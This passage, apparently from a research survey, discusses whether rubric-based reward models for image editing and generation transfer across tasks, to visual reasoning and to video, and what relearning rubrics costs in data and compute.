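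The rubrics that Gemini wrote for RubricRM's training data differ between image editing and generation. In the editing rubrics, the largest group of criteria (20.9%) concerns preserving the source image, and another 5.8% concerns preserving the main subject. The generation rubrics have neither group, and their largest are visual quality (17.9%) and accurate subjects (14.9%). Criteria about artefacts and realism appear in both tasks, so they would be the natural ones to reuse.

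ARR's generation and editing rubrics cover the same ten themes, which makes it easy to test whether criteria transfer between the two tasks. A researcher could replace the editing rubric with the generation rubric, keep the rest of the editing prompt the same, and run the judge on the 1,000 editing pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The judge might perform nearly as well as with the editing rubric, because the surrounding prompt already includes an instruction to compare each edit with the original image. That would suggest that the rubric's exact wording adds little.

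In *Rubric-CEPR* (2026), the trained editor improves on Qwen-Image-Edit on average over 11 kinds of edit in GEdit-Bench and gets worse at none of them. The gains are largest for changes of style, edits to photos of people and changes of tone, and smallest for changes of colour. These results concern the editor, and they don't show that a rubric for one kind of edit can judge another.

#### From images to reasoning and video

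Criteria for visual reasoning are harder to reuse because they are most useful when they are specific. "Reads Tuesday's bar as 55" applies to only one question about one chart. A developer could generalise it to "reads every value in the chart correctly", but the judge would then have to work out the values itself, and the judges in AutoRubric, V-Rubrics and RLR³ can't see the image. In AutoRubric's experiments, general instructions did worse than specific checkpoints and slightly worse than no rubric.

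The ability to write criteria may transfer more easily than the criteria themselves. Proxy-GRM writes a new rubric for each pair, and Qiu and colleagues tested it on mathematics, coding and safety as well as ordinary questions about pictures. They describe its input as a question with a single image, so the 25 video pairs in MM-RLHF-Reward Bench are a small test of Proxy-GRM on a new medium.

Supervised training alone gets 22 of the 25 video pairs right. Reinforcement learning lowers this to 17 without a proxy and to 20 with Proxy-SFT. The other seven proxies give between 19 and 22. So every proxy seems to prevent some of the loss on video, but 25 pairs are too few to rely on, and none of the proxies beats supervised training alone.

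Judging generated video would need new criteria. If a loaf changed shape halfway through a clip, every frame could still show three good loaves, and the clip would pass a rubric for still images. Kan, Wang and colleagues say consistency over time is the main thing RubricRM would have to add, and they leave video to future work.

#### The cost of starting again

Transfer matters less if relearning a rubric takes little data and compute. ARR needs about 100 preference pairs for a new task. AutoRubric-T2I needs 256 for learning and some more for validation, and Kao and colleagues estimate that the whole search takes two to four hours on four A6000 graphics cards. Most of that time is spent on roughly 180,000 judge calls, while writing the criteria takes only 320 calls to Gemini.

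A developer who moves from generation to editing can learn new criteria from a few hundred human choices instead of relying on the old ones. Moving a trained rubric writer takes more data, and RubricRM's editing model needed about 30,000 labelled pairs.
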